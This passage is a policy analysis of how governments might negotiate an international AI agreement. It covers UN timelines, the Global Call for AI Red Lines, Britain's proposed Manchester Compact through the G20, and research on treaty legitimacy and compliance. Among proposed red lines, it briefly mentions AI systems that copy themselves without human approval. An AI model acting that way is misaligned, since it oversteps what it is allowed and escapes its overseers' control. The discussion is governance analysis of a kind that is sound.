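Governments could save time by preparing earlier. The current Assembly session runs until September 2027, and in the next few months the Assembly could pass a resolution asking the new Secretary-General to set out options for an AI agreement before the review. The tax process started in a similar way. Such a request would be easier to pass than a mandate because it commits nobody to a treaty. Delegations would then arrive in September with specific choices to discuss.

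The Security Council offers a faster route in theory, because it can impose duties on all states without each having to ratify a treaty. In 2004 it required every country to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution, and the United States would probably do so.

### The proposals now in circulation

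Campaigners set the earliest deadline. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which Maria Ressa announced at the UN that September, urged governments to agree on clear international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, all research organisations, coordinated the call.

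The signatories left the exact limits to governments. The organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human approval. These limits would need different kinds of checking. Other states could hardly verify a government's promise to keep AI away from its nuclear launch decisions without seeing its most secret systems. Testing whether a commercial model can copy itself is easier, if the developer allows access.

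With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement and have no mandate to negotiate one. The deadline was never realistic for a treaty. Governments could have met it with a short political declaration, but the United States opposed global rules throughout the year. The campaign helped bring the term "red lines" into UN debates, and Guterres made red lines one of his priorities in Geneva.

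Ressa and Yoshua Bengio both supported the call before they became co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. Experts are entitled to political opinions, and their support does not make the Panel's findings wrong. But a government that opposes red lines can cite that support when the co-chairs present themselves as neutral suppliers of evidence, so it helps that the Panel itself has not recommended red lines.

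In September 2026, just before the General Assembly's high-level week, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. At the Security Council, China asked for a UN framework, and Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards. Many more governments mentioned AI than asked for a specific instrument. The Center on International Cooperation's account of the week describes concerns about control, accountability and fair access, which could lead to three different agreements.

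Guterres became more specific in November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated his Geneva proposals on frontier AI to the Security Council. He also asked states to use the Dialogue and the Panel to work towards a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he called for the framework within a year and suggested that countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

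A year from then is November 2027, two months after the review begins. States could agree on a non-binding framework by that date if the co-chairs used their consultations to prepare one. Under normal UN procedure, states could not conclude a treaty by then. Guterres will also have left office, so the deadline depends on a successor who may not support it.

#### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed to work through the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham wanted to use the presidency to bring about a global agreement and presented Britain as an honest broker.

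On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and people can detect when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
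- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These details could make the British plan more useful than most statements of principle. The guardrails on incidents and independent checks are specific enough to turn into duties, and the institute has experience of testing models. The guardrail on control is much harder to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Governments could promise that people will always keep control of AI, but nobody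 yet knows how to guarantee it.

Burnham has not described the Compact as a treaty, and G20 leaders normally issue political declarations. They also decide by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken the text. The G20's advantage is that it includes both leading AI powers and is small enough for leaders to bargain directly.

Britain has decided to seek this international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This sequence makes sense if the government wants to avoid writing rules it soon has to change. But it weakens Britain's example, because Burnham is asking other countries to make developers accept independent checks that no dedicated British law yet requires.

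### Who should write the first text

Supporters of an AI agreement disagree about who should write the first draft. Some want the UN to write it with every state present. Others want a smaller group to write it and invite the rest to join. Still others think the UN should contribute evidence and endorsement to agreements made elsewhere.

#### A UN text from the start

Camelli and de Mooij make the most detailed case for the UN. They think rules written by a club of countries, or left to the market, would reflect the interests of the few who control advanced AI. They say the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people who live with the results. They also argue that climate, migration and health policy advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes, and they propose the same for AI.

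The proposed plan would take 24 months. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the scope and outline, and a year on thematic discussions based on the Panel's work. In the last six months, they would turn a zero draft into a negotiating text and send it to the General Assembly. The small support secretariat recommended in the plan would give the Dialogue some of the continuity it now lacks.

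Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to lead to a negotiated text with "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states, but they describe the Dialogue itself as a "non-negotiating format". The co-chairs can collect material under their present mandate, but governments would need to authorise negotiations. The plan is also behind schedule, because the first Dialogue ended with four broad areas of convergence and no agreed outline.

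Guterres and China also want the UN to have the central role. Guterres stresses independent oversight, but China stresses the equal rights of states and access for developing countries. A government can therefore support a UN-led process and still oppose the inspections that other supporters expect from it.

#### A smaller group first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, restrict some research and track advanced chips to check that members comply. The draft starts with these two countries because an agreement without them could not stop the most advanced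 projects.

The concentration of computing power in the two countries supports that choice. A small group can also discuss intelligence and company secrets more freely than 193 delegations. But a small group is faster only if its members want the same thing, and the two governments needed for this treaty are rivals that have so far agreed only on a channel for incidents and further talks.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a group could grow. An international organisation would certify countries whose rules for AI developers met a common standard. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. This would give governments outside the group a commercial reason to join, even if they had no part in writing the standard.

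The same incentive is why many developing countries would object. If access to chips depends on accepting rules written by others, a government can say it was forced to consent. Zambia's group of states had already raised a similar concern in Geneva. The objection would be weaker if new members could vote on changes to the standard and receive help to meet it.

Burnham's plan is a milder version of the small-group approach. The G20 includes large developing economies and the African Union, and the proposed text would carry no trade penalties. He has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, but he has not said how states outside the G20 would join the Compact or change it.

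#### A division of labour

Klein and Patrick (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, think AI raises too many kinds of problem for one institution to govern. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, they expect several overlapping bodies to handle different tasks. In Geneva, Britain took a similar view of the UN's role.

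If this approach were applied to frontier AI, the Panel would assess the risks and a smaller group would write the rules. Other governments would comment through the Dialogue, and the General Assembly would endorse the result. De Mooij's October article for the Center on International Cooperation describes something like this already happening. He saw coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and universal UN processes "where these efforts might eventually meet".

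The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that two rival powers can draft a treaty that most other countries then join. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva in 1967. Other countries obtained changes, including a clearer commitment to negotiate on disarmament, and the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Almost every state has since joined, although France and China waited until 1992. But many non-nuclear states think the nuclear powers never kept their commitment on disarmament, which explains some of the distrust.

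Endorsement is therefore most useful while other states can still change the text. A small group that brought a finished agreement to New York would be asking more than 170 governments to approve a text they could not influence. If the group circulated a draft before the second Dialogue, governments could respond in May and include their objections in the common understandings.

The case for a smaller group is stronger than the case for a universal committee on rules for training and testing frontier models, because wide membership cannot make up for the absence of the countries where developers work. There is much less reason to leave any country out at the start when the work is training officials, protecting children or sharing incident reports.

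### Does an equal say make states comply?

Guterres told the first Dialogue that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Legitimacy in this sense means governments accept a rule as rightfully made, even when they dislike its content. The UN's claim to legitimacy rests on giving every state a seat and a vote.

An equal say could improve compliance. Delegates can warn others about duties their country lacks the staff or money to carry out. A minister who helped write a treaty can defend it at home as more than a foreign demand. A government that lost an argument after a fair hearing may accept the result more readily than one that nobody consulted.

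Experiments with people support part of this. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had participants play a game in which each could gain by letting a partner down. Groups could vote to penalise that behaviour, but a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided at random whether to impose the penalty. People cooperated more under the penalty when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The random decisions help to rule out the explanation that cooperative groups simply vote for stricter rules. But the result may not apply to states, which have parliaments, armies and AI companies to protect.

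Evidence from treaties is more mixed. Many states that voted against starting the cybercrime talks signed the convention after bargaining over its text, which fits the argument. However, signing doesn't show that a state will comply. Those states also got the text narrowed, so it is hard to tell how much of their support came from the fair procedure and how much from the narrower text.

High compliance can also be misleading. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states often keep their treaty promises because the promises require little change. A universal AI agreement might have high compliance for the same reason. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the inclusivity behind the UN's legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder, and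 warns of a "lowest common denominator", a text weak enough for every government to accept.

The Financial Action Task Force is a more direct counterexample to the legitimacy argument. Its roughly 40 members write standards against money laundering that more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow. Most had no equal say in writing them and committed largely because a poor rating can make foreign banks and investors wary. Countries under such pressure may pass laws without enforcing them much, but the example shows that standards can be widely accepted without equal participation.

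For frontier AI, compliance by a few governments matters most at present. Malawi regarding a treaty as fair, for example, does not make a laboratory in California any safer. Wider acceptance becomes more important if developers can avoid strict rules by moving their training to another country, or if chips reach buyers through states outside the treaty.

A larger study suggests how to attract those governments without stripping the treaty of its substance. Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They found that precise obligations reduced participation and that provisions for assistance raised it substantially, but found no negative effect from monitoring and enforcement. Environmental treaties rarely restrict companies as strategically important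 as AI developers, so the finding on monitoring may not carry over to the United States or China. The finding on assistance is more relevant to the Group of 77, since it suggests that poorer countries would value training and computing power written into the treaty at least as much as an equal role in drafting it.
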